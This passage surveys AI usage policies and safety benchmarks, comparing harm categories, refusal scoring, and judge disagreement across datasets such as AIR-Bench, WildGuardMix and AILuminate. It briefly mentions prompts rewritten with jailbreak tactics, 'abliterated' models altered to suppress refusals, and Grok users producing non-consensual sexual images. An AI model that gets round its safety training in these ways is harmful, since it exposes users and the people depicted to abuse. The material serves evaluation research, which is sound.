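The policies partly agree on high-stakes decisions. Google and OpenAI prohibit automating them without human supervision or review, and Anthropic permits them with a qualified reviewer. SpaceXSI forbids customers to make "high-stakes automated decisions" about people and doesn't say whether a human check would make them acceptable.

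Meta and DeepSeek organise their terms too differently for a comparable count, but the subjects they include or omit are still informative. Meta's *Llama 3 Acceptable Use Policy* groups many of its rules under the "risk of death or bodily harm", which is close to sorting by kind of harm. The policy names weapons, self-harm, harassment, fraud and privacy, but has no separate clauses on adult pornography, hate speech or elections. It covers an older model that Meta still offers and is a poor guide to the company's current products. Meta's hosted models come under a separate policy, according to ConductAtlas's record of the August 2026 terms. Hugging Face's *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer* (2026) reports that Meta also released a newer open model that month under the Apache 2.0 licence, which contains no restrictions on use.

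DeepSeek's *Terms of Use* (2026) put more emphasis on feelings, prohibiting content that is offensive or vulgar, or that may "embarrass or upset another", a much lower threshold than harassment. They also ban pornography, terrorism, impersonation and the exploitation of minors, but do not name weapons, self-harm or elections. In 2024 Klyman found that DeepSeek, like Baidu, banned content that subverts state power or damages the honour of the state. The prohibited uses listed in DeepSeek's English terms of March 2026 include no such rule, though they do include a general ban on whatever the law forbids.

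### What the number of clauses measures

A clause count reflects how much effort drafters put into a subject, which may depend on more than its danger. Some subjects need more text because acceptable and unacceptable uses look alike. Security testers probe networks with the same methods as attackers, so Anthropic follows its eight clauses on computer systems with a paragraph that permits authorised testing. Its nine clauses on surveillance and law enforcement also come with a long list of exceptions, including fraud detection and journalism.

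Some of the wording in usage policies comes from legislation. The EU's AI Act refers to people who are vulnerable because of their "age, disability or a specific social or economic situation". Anthropic's clause on exploitative practices uses almost the same phrase and gives pyramid schemes and predatory lending as examples of such practices. Where drafters follow a statute this closely, the number of clauses partly reflects how legislators divided the subject.

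Usage policies also contain clauses that protect commercial interests. OpenAI's *November 2026 Usage Policies update* (2026) summarises the latest revision in four points. Two restrict companies that train rival models on OpenAI's output or resell access to its models. Of the other two, one concerns children and high-stakes uses, and the other concerns national security.

As with Google's policy, the number of clauses in SpaceXSI's policy measures neither the severity of a harm nor enforcement. The policy has one clause on weapons of mass destruction and six that mainly protect the company's own service from copying, scraping, jailbreaks and similar interference.

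Clauses vary just as much in breadth. Anthropic's policy uses one clause to ban breaking any other applicable law and one to ban erotic chats. Comparing clauses is safer within a policy than between policies, since one team of drafters is more likely to divide its subjects consistently, though the Anthropic example shows that breadth can vary widely within a policy too.

### Earlier counts used other units

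Klyman's 127 restrictions are subjects, not clauses. Klyman read the policies of 30 developers line by line, listed every distinct prohibited use, and then rechecked each policy against the full list. A policy scored 1 for a subject if it used nearly identical language and 0 otherwise. A policy could therefore score on several subjects with a single clause against threats, intimidation and defamation, but would score on only one with five clauses about spam.

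In April 2024, the policies varied widely in how many of the 127 subjects they named. Anthropic's named 69, OpenAI's and Cohere's named 46 each, and the policy of the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi named only six. Misinformation and harassment each appeared in 26 of the 30 policies. Privacy, discrimination and harm to children each appeared in 21, weapons and surveillance in seven, and plagiarism in four.

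Klyman suggests that some developers respond more to political and reputational risk than to assessments of harm, because more of them named misinformation than child sexual abuse material. Another possible explanation is that developers didn't need to name child sexual abuse material, because all 30 policies prohibited illegal content, which includes it in most countries. Many false statements are legal, so a developer who wants to prohibit them has to say so.

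Klyman also measured agreement between pairs of developers as the share of the 127 subjects on which both scored 1 or both scored 0. Anthropic's agreement was below 0.6 with each of the six other developers whose models Amazon Web Services distributed, which would make it hard for Amazon to apply one set of rules to all of them. Because the measure also counts subjects that neither policy mentions as agreement, two developers with very short policies look similar even if the few things they prohibit are different.

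In *AI Risk Categorization Decoded (AIR 2024)*, researchers from Virtue AI, Virginia Tech, Stanford and other institutions extracted risks from 16 policies by nine developers and from eight government policies in the EU, the United States and China. They reworded overlapping risks in common terms and grouped them from the bottom up into 314 detailed categories, then 45 groups, 16 broader classes and four top-level classes.

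At the top level, legal and rights-related risks have the most categories, with 145, followed by content safety with 79, societal risks with 52, and system and operational risks with 38. But the researchers created most of the 145 by combination. They paired each way of violating privacy with each type of sensitive data, which produced 72 categories, and each discriminatory activity with each of 20 protected characteristics, which produced 60 more. Without those pairs, only 13 categories would remain. The clause count also puts rights first and isn't inflated by such pairings, so it is better evidence that drafters write a lot about rights.

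The taxonomy is more useful for finding gaps. The researchers grouped the 16 company policies into 13 sets to compare them. All 13 mentioned privacy and harassment, but only the one from Stability AI, which makes image generators, specifically covered non-consensual nudity. By December 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXSI all had a clause on sexual images of people without their consent.

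No company in the 2024 comparison addressed the disempowerment of workers, although a White House executive order did. The four current policies still have no clause on job losses or worse working conditions. They do regulate some decisions about individual workers, and OpenAI prohibits software that infers employees' emotions except for medical or safety reasons.

The researchers also found that companies often prohibit more than regulators require. The binding parts of the EU AI Act covered seven of the 45 groups, while the policies of DeepSeek, Anthropic, OpenAI and Stability AI each covered more than 70 percent of them.

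### A five-company comparison against the texts

In *Regulatory gray areas of LLM Terms*, Davidson, Burnat and colleagues (2026) compared the terms of Anthropic, OpenAI, DeepSeek, Google and xAI as of November 2025. They started with Anthropic's terms because these were the most comprehensive, listed each clause, checked the other four companies' terms against the list, and added any clauses Anthropic's terms lacked. Of the 15 general categories in their summary table, Anthropic covers all 15, OpenAI 13, Google 10, DeepSeek 8 and xAI 7.

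The table understates Google's coverage. Google has not changed its policy since December 2024, so its current text was in force when Davidson and colleagues collected the terms. They leave Google blank on computer systems, although it prohibits malware and disruption of "Google's or others' infrastructure or services". They also leave it blank on privacy, although one clause names privacy and another bans tracking people without consent. The blank for surveillance conflicts with their own discussion, which mentions the tracking clause. With these three entries corrected, Google would cover 13 categories, as many as OpenAI.

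The choice of categories may explain the omissions. Davidson and colleagues took the categories from Anthropic's and OpenAI's headings, whereas Google puts its privacy rules under a heading about dangerous or illegal activities. A company whose headings supply the categories will also tend to score well, so Anthropic's perfect result is less impressive than it looks.

DeepSeek's blank entries in the table are harder to judge because its terms have since changed. Davidson and colleagues found nothing on misinformation or high-stakes decisions. DeepSeek's March 2026 terms forbid users to produce false information and require human review of important decisions about people, but DeepSeek may have added those passages later. On fraud, Davidson and colleagues leave DeepSeek blank in the table but credit all five companies in the discussion with some language about fraud, deception or scams. SpaceXSI's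 current policy likewise names weapons and hacking, which have no entry for xAI in the table.

Davidson and colleagues give an example of why specific wording might matter. They report that Grok users generated at least 20,000 sexualised images, including images of real women and children, in the weeks after 25 December 2025. xAI's terms prohibited the images of children but had no specific clause on intimate images of adults made without their consent. DeepSeek's policy also lacked one, as did Anthropic's, whose version then in force dated from 15 September 2025 (*Usage policy update*, 2025). OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2025) already prohibited non-consensual intimate content.

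Anthropic has since added such a clause, while DeepSeek still relies on its general ban on pornography. SpaceXSI now forbids "undressing or nudifying real persons", but this rule doesn't cover people who use Grok inside the social network X, who are subject to X's terms instead. A clause can also achieve little by itself, since the images of children appeared even though xAI had prohibited them from the start.

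Davidson and colleagues were mainly concerned with researchers, for whom a single broad clause can make it unclear whether a whole method is allowed. Anthropic bans systems that infer a person's emotions except for medical or safety reasons, which could rule out studies of sentiment in social media posts. OpenAI's ban on predicting crime from personal traits could affect work on the warning signs of terrorism. A psychologist who tells volunteers they are chatting with a human and reveals the truth afterwards may break Anthropic's rule on impersonation. Davidson and colleagues propose a standard addendum that would permit genuine research under ethical oversight.

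## How refusal datasets and safety benchmarks divide

Offence takes up a much larger share of safety tests than of usage policies. It accounts for 13 to 22 percent of the harmful prompts in five widely used test sets, while none of the four policies gives it more than 10 percent of its clauses. Harms to computer systems and providers take up a smaller share of tests than of policies, and violations of rights rank at or near the top in both. These patterns arise partly because most researchers did not start from company policies when they chose what to test.

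### Where the categories and prompts came from

*AIR-BENCH 2024* (Zeng, Yang and colleagues, 2024) is the set closest to policy. It has prompts for each of the 314 lowest-level categories of the AIR 2024 taxonomy, which came from company and government policies. Language models drafted the prompts, and people edited them, usually over two or three rounds, until each category had 5 to 10 good ones. A model then added versions in uncommon dialects and versions with appeals to authority, which brought the total to 5,694. Some prompts are very detailed. In one, the user gives the salary, debts and savings of an invented single mother in Miami and tells the model to predict her credit score.

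Xie, Qi and colleagues (2024) built the 44 categories of *SORRY-Bench* from earlier datasets. They merged the categories of ten datasets and split vague ones, such as "illegal activities", into narrower ones, such as fraud and animal-related crimes. GPT-4 then sorted the old prompts into the new categories, and four of the researchers reviewed the prompts that did not fit and revised the list of categories. The team wrote new prompts for categories that had too few, ending with 10 in each. Only 26 of the 440 prompts are identical to prompts in the earlier datasets.

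Two other sets take their categories from the taxonomy of Weidinger and colleagues. For *Do-Not-Answer* (2023), Wang, Li and colleagues kept five of the taxonomy's six risk areas. They dropped the one on automation, access and environmental harm because they assumed a text-only model that can't operate other software. That decision excluded much of what counts as societal harm from the start. GPT-4 tended to decline when they asked it for harmful questions, so they gave it an invented earlier conversation in which it appeared to have already listed some. They removed or rewrote questions that turned out to be harmless, such as how to scare someone, and kept 939.

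In *WildGuard*, Rao, Han and colleagues (2024) built WildGuardMix to train and test a classifier that detects harmful prompts, harmful responses and refusals. GPT-4 wrote most of the harmful prompts from short topics such as "body shaming". The researchers then had many of them rewritten with jailbreak tactics collected from real conversations. These tactics are ways of phrasing a request to get past a model's safety training.

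AILuminate comes from MLCommons, a nonprofit whose board includes small and large companies and academics. A working group open to anyone chose its 12 hazards by consensus, as Ghosh, Luger and colleagues (2025), in *AILuminate*, describe:

- **Physical hazards:** violent crimes, sex-related crimes, child sexual exploitation, suicide and self-harm, and indiscriminate weapons.
- **Nonphysical hazards:** intellectual property, defamation, nonviolent crimes, hate and privacy.
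- **Contextual hazards:** sexual content, and specialised advice on elections, money, health or law.

An organisation can leave out contextual hazards that don't matter for its product. Some hazard definitions are narrow: defamation covers only verifiably false statements about living people, and specialised advice is acceptable with a disclaimer, even if it is inaccurate. Three hired suppliers wrote the prompts. MLCommons keeps the 12,000 official prompts secret so that developers cannot train on them, and a practice set of the same size is partly public.

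### The count

The count follows the procedure used for the policies, except that the unit is the prompt, and each prompt is assigned its category's kind of harm. Catch-all categories such as "assisting illegal activities" go to the remainder because the label doesn't identify a victim. The AIR-Bench column gives shares of its 314 categories, which only approximate shares of prompts because each category has between 15 and 30 prompts. The WildGuardMix column covers only the 754 harmful prompts in the test portion. Both averages weight every dataset or policy equally.

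| Kind of harm (own count) | AIR-Bench | SORRY-Bench | Do-Not-Answer | WildGuardMix | AILuminate | Average of tests | Average of policies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physical injury | 9% | 18% | 0 | 5% | 25% | 11% | 14% |
| Distress | 4% | 7% | 7% | 6% | 0 | 5% | 5% |
| Offence | 13% | 14% | 19% | 22% | 17% | 17% | 4% |
| Deception | 5% | 14% | 19% | 20% | 8% | 13% | 18% |
| Violation of rights | 52% | 25% | 33% | 21% | 42% | 35% | 30% |
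| Societal harm | 11% | 11% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 5% | 3% |
| Remainder | 6% | 11% | 22% | 25% | 8% | 15% | 26% |

Offence makes up a larger share of the tests than of the policies, mostly because of hate speech and stereotypes, which researchers were already studying before chatbots were common. Röttger, Pernisi and colleagues (2024), in *SafetyPrompts*, reviewed 144 open safety datasets and found that 14 of the 25 published between 2018 and 2021 were about social bias. If hate speech and stereotypes counted under rights, offence would average about 7 percent of the tests and 3 percent of the policies, a much smaller gap.

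The remainder shrinks the most. None of the five sets has a category for training a rival model on a provider's output or for reselling access, though OpenAI's policy covers both. These are hard to test with a prompt, since one ordinary request doesn't reveal that a competitor is collecting the answers. Attacks on computer systems have their own categories in AIR-Bench, SORRY-Bench and WildGuardMix, where they make up 4 to 6 percent. Much of what is left is in the remainder only because its labels are vague. WildGuardMix files 98 test prompts under "other harms", and Do-Not-Answer has 203 questions about illegal, unethical or unsafe acts of no particular kind.

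Rights is the largest group in every set except WildGuardMix, where offence has two more prompts, but the harms in that group differ from those in the policies. The abuse or sexualisation of children makes up about 8 percent of the policy clauses and the same share of AILuminate. It is only one of SORRY-Bench's 44 categories, and neither Do-Not-Answer nor WildGuardMix lists it among its main harm types. Unqualified advice makes up five of SORRY-Bench's 11 rights categories.

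Rights make up 52 percent of AIR-Bench, but the privacy and discrimination pairings in its taxonomy inflate that share. Across its 45 broader groups, rights fall to 24 percent, and offence and societal harm rise to 18 percent each.

The figures for physical injury range from zero to a quarter. Do-Not-Answer's figure is zero largely because of its labels. A question about hurting someone would probably fall under illegal or unsafe acts, and the category for mental health crises, counted here as distress, also includes questions about self-harm. Labels also affect the deception figure for AILuminate, where "nonviolent crimes" combines fraud with theft, threats, drugs and hacking. The 8 percent shown for deception is all defamation, which counts as deception because the same statement would be acceptable if it were true.

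Two categories with nearly the same name fall under different kinds of harm. Do-Not-Answer's questions on "material harm" from misinformation ask for medical, legal or financial advice, so they count under rights, like other unqualified advice. The corresponding category in WildGuardMix counts as deception because Rao and colleagues describe it only as misinformation. Counting both as deception would move 7 percentage points of Do-Not-Answer from rights to deception.

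The *BeaverTails* dataset (2023) doesn't fit the table because its 14 harm categories apply to question-answer pairs. The same question can be unsafe with one answer and safe with another, so the labels classify answers. HarmBench sorts 510 harmful requests into seven broad categories, including "general harm".

### What equal numbers per category hide

SORRY-Bench and AILuminate give every category the same number of prompts, and AIR-Bench comes close. Xie and colleagues balanced SORRY-Bench because the ten earlier datasets, taken together, had about three times as many prompts on fraud as on self-harm, so a model could score well overall while handling self-harm badly. Equal numbers ensure each category gets some attention, and anyone who cares about one category can look up its result separately.

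The overall score is harder to defend as a measure of danger. Ghosh and colleagues separate a hazard, which is a possible source of harm, from a risk, which combines how likely an event is with how severe its consequences would be. They state that their taxonomy is for classifying hazardous content and was not made for assessing the risk of actual harm. The difference can be written out. If there are *k* categories with equal numbers of prompts and *uᵢ* is a model's unsafe rate in category *i*, the overall unsafe rate is

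(*u*₁ + *u*₂ + … + *uₖ*) / *k*

whereas the harm to expect from the model in use is closer to

*f*₁*u*₁*s*₁ + *f*₂*u*₂*s*₂ + … + *fₖuₖsₖ*

where *fᵢ* is how often people make such requests and *sᵢ* is the average damage from an unsafe answer.

Suppose half of a test's prompts are about nerve gas and half are about defamation. Model A gives unsafe answers to 2 percent of the nerve gas prompts and none of the defamation prompts, and model B does the reverse. Both have an overall unsafe rate of 1 percent. Now suppose people ask for defamation a thousand times as often as they ask about nerve gas, but an unsafe answer about nerve gas does a million times as much damage on average. Model A would then do a thousand times as much harm as model B. These numbers are invented, and real ones would be hard to get.

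Equal numbers of prompts per category also give extra weight to any subject that the researchers happened to divide finely. AILuminate has one category for all specialised advice, while SORRY-Bench has five, including one each for medical, financial and legal advice. In AIR-Bench, the privacy and discrimination pairings account for 132 of the 314 categories, so a model that is good at refusing those requests has a large advantage in any average over categories.

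An average refusal rate can hide large differences even within a narrow subject. Zeng and colleagues tested 22 models, one of which, Claude 3 Sonnet, refused 70 percent of requests for automated decisions about people. It refused more than 90 percent of those about social scoring or insurance, but fewer than 20 percent of those about housing or jobs.

Small categories also make results more sensitive to single answers. One different answer moves the result for a 10-prompt SORRY-Bench category by 10 percentage points, compared with 0.1 points for an AILuminate hazard with 1,000 prompts. Researchers still use small, equal samples. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (Broadwater, 2026) used five AIR-Bench prompts from each of 18 categories, although its purpose was to test each prompt many times.

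### Policy categories that earlier benchmarks missed

Before writing AIR-Bench, Zeng and colleagues counted how many of the 45 broader policy groups three existing benchmarks covered. HarmBench covered 12. HEx-PHI, a set of 330 prompts, covered 23. SALAD-Bench, which merges eight earlier sets into about 21,000 prompts, covered 32. HEx-PHI covered more groups than HarmBench with fewer prompts, probably because its categories are based on OpenAI's and Meta's policies, while HarmBench concentrates on catastrophic risks.

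All three lacked prompts on automated decisions, non-consensual nudity, discouraging people from voting, unfair market practices, sowing division and discrimination against protected groups. The conference version, *AIR-Bench 2024*, singles out discrimination, intimate imagery and automated decisions in high-risk sectors. These are all rights violations, so the tests omit some important ones even though a high share of their content concerns rights.

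Some gaps are more serious than others. One missing group, "disrupting social order", appears only in Chinese regulations and includes damaging the state's honour, which many researchers would deliberately leave out. The comparison also gives a group on monetised sexual content the same weight as one on weapons.

Other benchmarks have filled some of the gaps. SORRY-Bench, from the same summer, has a category for advice on discrimination. AILuminate mentions non-consensual sharing of intimate content as one example of a sex-related crime. It has no hazard category for automated decisions, and Ghosh and colleagues leave bias for future work. Of the five sets in the table, only AIR-Bench has a separate category for intimate imagery, one of its 314, while all four current policies have a clause on it.

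### Many datasets, few independent sources

The review by Röttger and colleagues covers 144 datasets published from June 2018 to December 2024, 59 of them in 2024. They sorted the datasets by purpose: 53 test safety broadly, 33 test social bias, 25 test one narrow aspect of safety, 23 concern moral or social values, and 10 have other uses.

These datasets are less independent than the total suggests. In 2024, 34 of the 59 new sets reused older data in whole or in part, compared with 10 of 43 the year before. SORRY-Bench and SALAD-Bench, for instance, both draw on Do-Not-Answer. If several benchmarks have little or nothing on the same kind of harm, they may have inherited the gap from a common source. For the same reason, when several benchmarks emphasize a kind of harm, that is weaker evidence of its importance than it seems.

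Few of the prompts come from ordinary use. About half of the datasets were written by hand, mostly by the researchers themselves. Language models generated every prompt in 21 of the 102 datasets published since 2023. The division by kind of harm therefore mainly reflects what researchers considered harmful and which harmful prompts the models they used generated, and it is poor evidence of what people ask chatbots.

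*Surfacing Semantic Orthogonality Across Model Safety Benchmarks* (Bennion, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) compared the wording of prompts from WildGuardMix, BeaverTails, AILuminate, AEGIS 2.0 and GretelAI directly, without relying on anyone's labels. A small language model turned each prompt into a list of numbers, with similar lists for prompts with similar meanings. The researchers reduced each list to a point on a two-dimensional map, and an algorithm grouped neighbouring points. Six groups gave the best fit, with a separation score of about 0.47, where 1 would mean perfectly distinct groups. GPT-4 then read a few prompts from each group and gave the groups names, which included hate, self-harm, illegal weapons, privacy and criminal planning.

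Bennion and colleagues conclude that GretelAI concentrates on privacy and WildGuardMix on self-harm. The finding about WildGuardMix is hard to reconcile with the dataset's category counts, in which mental health and over-reliance make up 6 percent of the harmful test prompts and about 4 percent of the harmful training items. Prompt length may explain the discrepancy. Half of the sampled WildGuardMix prompts are longer than 700 characters, while the medians for AILuminate, BeaverTails and AEGIS are between 55 and 136, so the algorithm may have grouped some prompts by style. GPT-4 also named each group from only four prompts and had to choose from AEGIS's categories. The category counts are better evidence of what WildGuardMix contains.

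### Coverage by language

All these shares describe tests in English. Röttger and colleagues found that 113 of the 144 datasets were only in English. AILuminate's first version was also only in English, with French, Hindi and Chinese to follow.

A multilingual dataset may have very little material in some of its languages. *Language-Specific Gaps in AI Safety Training Datasets* (Onuoha, Sunu and Sikiru, 2026) examined 20 datasets for hate speech, harassment, self-harm, extremism, sexual content and misinformation, assessing their Hausa, Swahili and French portions separately. It found no material on self-harm or sexual content originally written in Hausa or Swahili. Nearly every English dataset, by contrast, includes material on suicide. Hate speech was better covered because African researchers have built datasets for it, such as AfriHate.

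Translation fills the gap only partly. Onuoha and colleagues describe a 2026 project that put Hausa and Swahili material through the same translation and checking steps. The Swahili text easily passed the project's quality threshold, but a portion of the Hausa text fell below it. They also found text that its publishers described as native but that had been machine-translated from English.

The audit leaves out fraud and leaks of personal data, so it can't show whether coverage of deception and privacy is equally thin. At least one serious test of both exists in Swahili, with a contribution from Kenya's AI safety institute. Onuoha and colleagues warn that a reader who saw only that test might wrongly conclude that self-harm and hate speech had also been tested in Swahili.

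## What a refusal score measures

The share of a test's prompts that concern fraud or privacy shows how much its writers chose to ask about those harms, but not whether the score is a good measure of how a model handles them. The testers make several more choices between writing the prompts and publishing the score, and each can change the result.

### From a prompt to a percentage

Producing a refusal score takes five steps. The tester first sends the model a prompt, such as a request for a fake payslip, and the model responds. Models usually choose their words with some randomness, so a model may refuse a prompt on one run and answer it on the next. Yet testers often record only one response per prompt.

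In the third step, a scorer judges the response. The judge is usually another language model with written instructions. The judges in Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, for instance, read the prompt and the response and had to pick one of three labels: refusal, safe compliance or unsafe compliance. Other scorers give a number, perhaps from 1 to 5, and then need a fourth step, a threshold that separates safe from unsafe. The last step is an average. For *N* responses with scores *s*₁ to *s_N* and a threshold *t*,

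unsafe rate = (number of responses with *sᵢ* ≥ *t*) / *N*

The average discards most of the detail in the judge's assessments. In *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 166 rely mainly or entirely on pass-or-fail proportions like this one. Only 36 distinguish levels of severity, and 14 of those give a principled reason for their levels.

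### One answer, two labels

Suppose a user asks how to find out where a former colleague lives. The model replies that it won't help locate a private person. It then explains that data brokers compile home addresses from property records and marketing lists, and describes how people can have their own entries removed.

A strict scorer checks for specific details that a stalker could act on, and labels the response "safe" because it names no broker or search method. A broad scorer checks for any ethical concern, and labels the same response "unsafe" because it explains how a stranger might get an address. A judge with a five-point scale might give it a 3, which counts as safe if the threshold is 4 and unsafe if it is 3.

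Enough answers of this sort can reverse a comparison between models. In the invented example below, two models each respond to 100 prompts.

| | Flat refusals | Refusals with an explanation | Step-by-step help | Unsafe rate, strict scorer | Unsafe rate, broad scorer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 50 | 30 | 20 | 20% | 50% |
| Model B | 70 | 5 | 25 | 25% | 30% |

Model A ranks as safer under the strict scorer, and model B under the broad one. Someone who cares about usable instructions should prefer A, but they couldn't tell from the published rate alone which scorer produced it.

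### Refusal, useful detail, added ability and actual harm

A low unsafe rate might mean that a model refuses, that it gives no useful detail, that it doesn't make anyone more able to do harm, or that little harm occurs. Evidence for one of these is often weak evidence for the others.

Refusal is the easiest response to detect, but it can be a poor guide to whether an answer was good. *Narration-of-Thought* (2026), a paper on prompting models to reason about ethics, reports a test in which a classifier sorted responses to 100 unsafe prompts into refusing, hedging and engaging. Anthropic's models appeared to refuse rarely because the classifier counted replies as engaging when they pointed users to sources of support without helping with the harmful request. A refusal score penalises such a reply, even though it is probably better for a suicidal user than a bare refusal.

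OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) uses a "safe completion rate" instead of a refusal count. It measures how often the model's response and actions are allowed under OpenAI's safety policies, whether or not the model refused. This rate reflects the written policies more closely than a refusal count does, but it also changes when those policies change. OpenAI warns that its policies, graders and datasets change over time, so readers should generally not compare scores across system cards.

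Useful detail is harder to judge. AgentHarm, a test of whether AI agents carry out harmful multi-step tasks, gives credit for each grading criterion that the agent meets and leaves refusals out of the score. Other tests have a judge rate how specific and convincing a response is. A convincing recipe may still not work, and a judge model can't test it in a laboratory.

To measure added ability, testers have to compare what people can do with and without the model. Anthropic assesses this separately from refusals. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, the company judges that the model could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon, and it reports the results on harmful requests in another chapter. A model can refuse nearly every weapons request and still have this ability, which anyone who gets past the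 refusals could then use.

Actual harm also depends on how many people ask and what they do next. Yu and colleagues suggest partly correcting for this by multiplying the share of requests a model doesn't refuse by how common such requests are in WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations. In one benchmark, Claude 3 Haiku refused similar shares of self-harm prompts (97.8 percent) and hate prompts (95.1 percent), but the corrected estimates are about one unrefused self-harm request per 100,000 queries and about seven for hate. These figures estimate exposure, not whether anyone was hurt or how badly. OpenAI's error rates can't serve as exposure estimates because the company builds its main test from difficult cases that its existing models were handling badly.

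### Five scorers, the same answers

In *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments*, Khan and Hadfield-Menell (2026) tested how much the scorer affects results, using five benchmarks that all take their harm categories from major providers' usage policies. The last column of the table gives the average result when each scorer judges responses to its own benchmark's prompts.

| Benchmark | Judge model | Scale | What the scorer looks for | Average result |
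|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmEval | GPT-4o-mini | Yes or no | Any ethical concern | 0.568 |
| HEx-PHI | GPT-4o-mini | 1 to 5 | Degree of compliance that violates policy | 2.508 (a mean score, not a rate) |
| JailbreakBench | Llama-3-70B | Yes or no | Specific harmful details | 0.201 |
| StrongREJECT | GPT-4o-mini | 0 to 1 | An answer that is specific and convincing | 0.211 |
| ForbiddenQuestions | ChatGLM2-6B | Yes or no | Some level of answer | 0.974 |

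The averages cover 13 open models. Four are ordinary chat models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, three are "abliterated" versions, modified to suppress refusals, and six are popular fine-tuned versions, some specialised in finance or medicine. Each model answered each prompt once, and Khan and Hadfield-Menell ran all five scorers on that answer. With five sets of prompts, this gave 25 combinations of scorer and prompt set. Because the scorers rated the same answers, the models' behaviour can't be the reason when two scorers disagree about a set of prompts.

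Native unsafe rates, which use a benchmark's own prompts and scorer, ranged from 0.20 to 0.97, with ForbiddenQuestions the highest. Its rate is high largely because its scorer labels almost anything that resembles an answer as unsafe. When other scorers judged the answers to the same prompts, the unsafe rate fell to about 0.45 with StrongREJECT's scorer, 0.35 with HarmEval's, 0.29 with HEx-PHI's and 0.12 with JailbreakBench's. Khan and Hadfield-Menell therefore left the ForbiddenQuestions scorer out of comparisons that depend on telling models apart.

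Khan and Hadfield-Menell also measured how much a model's unsafe rate varies when only one component changes. The median standard deviation was 15.5 percentage points when they swapped scorers and 9.9 when they swapped prompts. The scorer mattered more for only eight of the 13 models, with a *p*-value of 0.05, and they call the comparison suggestive. The results are good evidence that the scorer matters a lot, but weaker evidence that it matters more than the prompts.

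JailbreakBench's strict scorer gave the most consistent results across prompt sets, with a standard deviation of 0.056, compared with around 0.14 for HarmEval's and StrongREJECT's. Khan and Hadfield-Menell attribute this to its clear criterion. It may also be partly because the scorer labels few responses unsafe, which leaves its results less room to vary. Among the prompt sets, HarmEval's produced the most disagreement between scorers (0.197). Its prompts were selected for highly toxic wording using a toxicity classifier, but such wording does not guarantee that a question has a clear safe or unsafe answer.

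The safest and least safe models were mostly the same whichever benchmark was used. Google's Gemma 2 was always among the three safest, and two of the abliterated models were always among the four least safe. Ranks in the middle changed much more, and one finance model's rank varied across nine positions. A single benchmark would therefore be least useful to a customer such as a bank choosing between two ordinary fine-tuned models, which is the sort of customer most likely to need one.

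The crossed design changes the judge model, its instructions and its threshold together, so it can't separate their effects. Al Hasan and Biswas come closer to isolating the judge model, because they gave two judge models the same instructions. Across 21 open models, the two judges' scores correlated almost perfectly for how often a model refused harmless prompts (0.990) but only weakly for how often it complied harmfully (0.356). Llama 3.1 8B's harmful compliance rate was 0.11 percent under one judge and 1.12 percent under the other. The judges' scores differed mostly on answers with disclaimers or indirect help, similar to the invented reply about the colleague's address.

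### Whether tests of the same harm agree

In 1959 the psychologists Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske proposed a way to check whether a test measures what its name suggests. For example, maths exams set by two different teachers should rank pupils more similarly than a maths exam and a history exam set by the same teacher. If they don't, the results may depend more on how each teacher sets and marks exams than on how much maths the pupils know.

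Khan and Hadfield-Menell applied this idea to harm categories. To get the convergent correlation for privacy, they ranked the models on one benchmark's privacy prompts, ranked them again on another's, and calculated how well the two orders matched. They then averaged over all pairs of benchmarks with a privacy category. The discriminant correlation compares the models' rankings on different harms within one benchmark, such as privacy and fraud. Both use Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for reversed ones. A category passes if its convergent correlation is higher than its discriminant correlation.

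The last column shows where each category would fall among the six kinds of harm used here.

| Category | Convergent | Discriminant | Difference | Nearest kind of harm (own sorting) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud and deception | 0.842 | 0.813 | +0.029 | Deception |
| Adult content | 0.849 | 0.843 | +0.006 | Offence |
| Physical harm | 0.803 | 0.797 | +0.006 | Physical injury |
| Economic harm | 0.812 | 0.809 | +0.003 | Varies |
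| Illegal activity | 0.778 | 0.804 | −0.026 | Remainder |
| Malware | 0.782 | 0.809 | −0.027 | Remainder |
| Financial advice | 0.630 | 0.659 | −0.029 | Violation of rights |
| Hate, harassment and violence | 0.387 | 0.719 | −0.332 | Offence, distress and physical injury |
| Political campaigning | 0.372 | 0.759 | −0.387 | Societal harm |
| Privacy | 0.290 | 0.685 | −0.395 | Violation of rights |

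Four categories pass, but the margins are tiny. For 13 models, Spearman's formula is

ρ = 1 − 6(*d*₁² + … + *d*₁₃²) / 2184

where *dᵢ* is the difference between model *i*'s two ranks. If two neighbouring models trade places in otherwise identical rankings, ρ falls from 1 to 0.9945. Averaging over several pairs of benchmarks makes the figures steadier, but differences of 0.003 or 0.006 are still too small to mean much. The top seven categories are better read as one group in which benchmarks agree about as well on the same harm as on different harms.

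Different benchmarks' safety rankings of models match less closely in the bottom three categories. They match least for privacy, where they barely match at all, even though the sample includes models with suppressed refusals, which should do badly on any test. Company policies devote more clauses to rights, which include privacy, than to any other kind of harm.

Khan and Hadfield-Menell read the prompts on which scorers disagreed most. Some are questions about how data breaches expose private information, and scorers differ on whether an explanation without instructions is unsafe. Others are about how a person might react if someone collected their travel history without consent. Others are in the first person, such as a request for ways "I could" get personal details by phone, and scorers differ on whether to weigh the stated intent or the content of the reply. For prompts about race and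 politics, models often refuse but explain why, and a broad scorer may flag the explanation.

The categories were also matched only by label. Two benchmarks may both have a "privacy" category, while one covers hacking into accounts and the other covers workplace cameras. "Hate, harassment and violence" combines three subjects, and each benchmark may mix them differently. Low agreement could therefore come from different definitions of the harm as well as from inconsistent scoring. The models are all small and open, so the results may not apply to the leading commercial ones.

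Small samples of models are another reason for caution. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) found an apparent trade-off between two benchmarks for AI agents, with a correlation of −0.64 across seven models, but the correlation was +0.02 across 18 models. The gaps for privacy and political campaigning are large, so they would probably shrink rather than disappear in a bigger sample, but nobody has yet repeated the category analysis.

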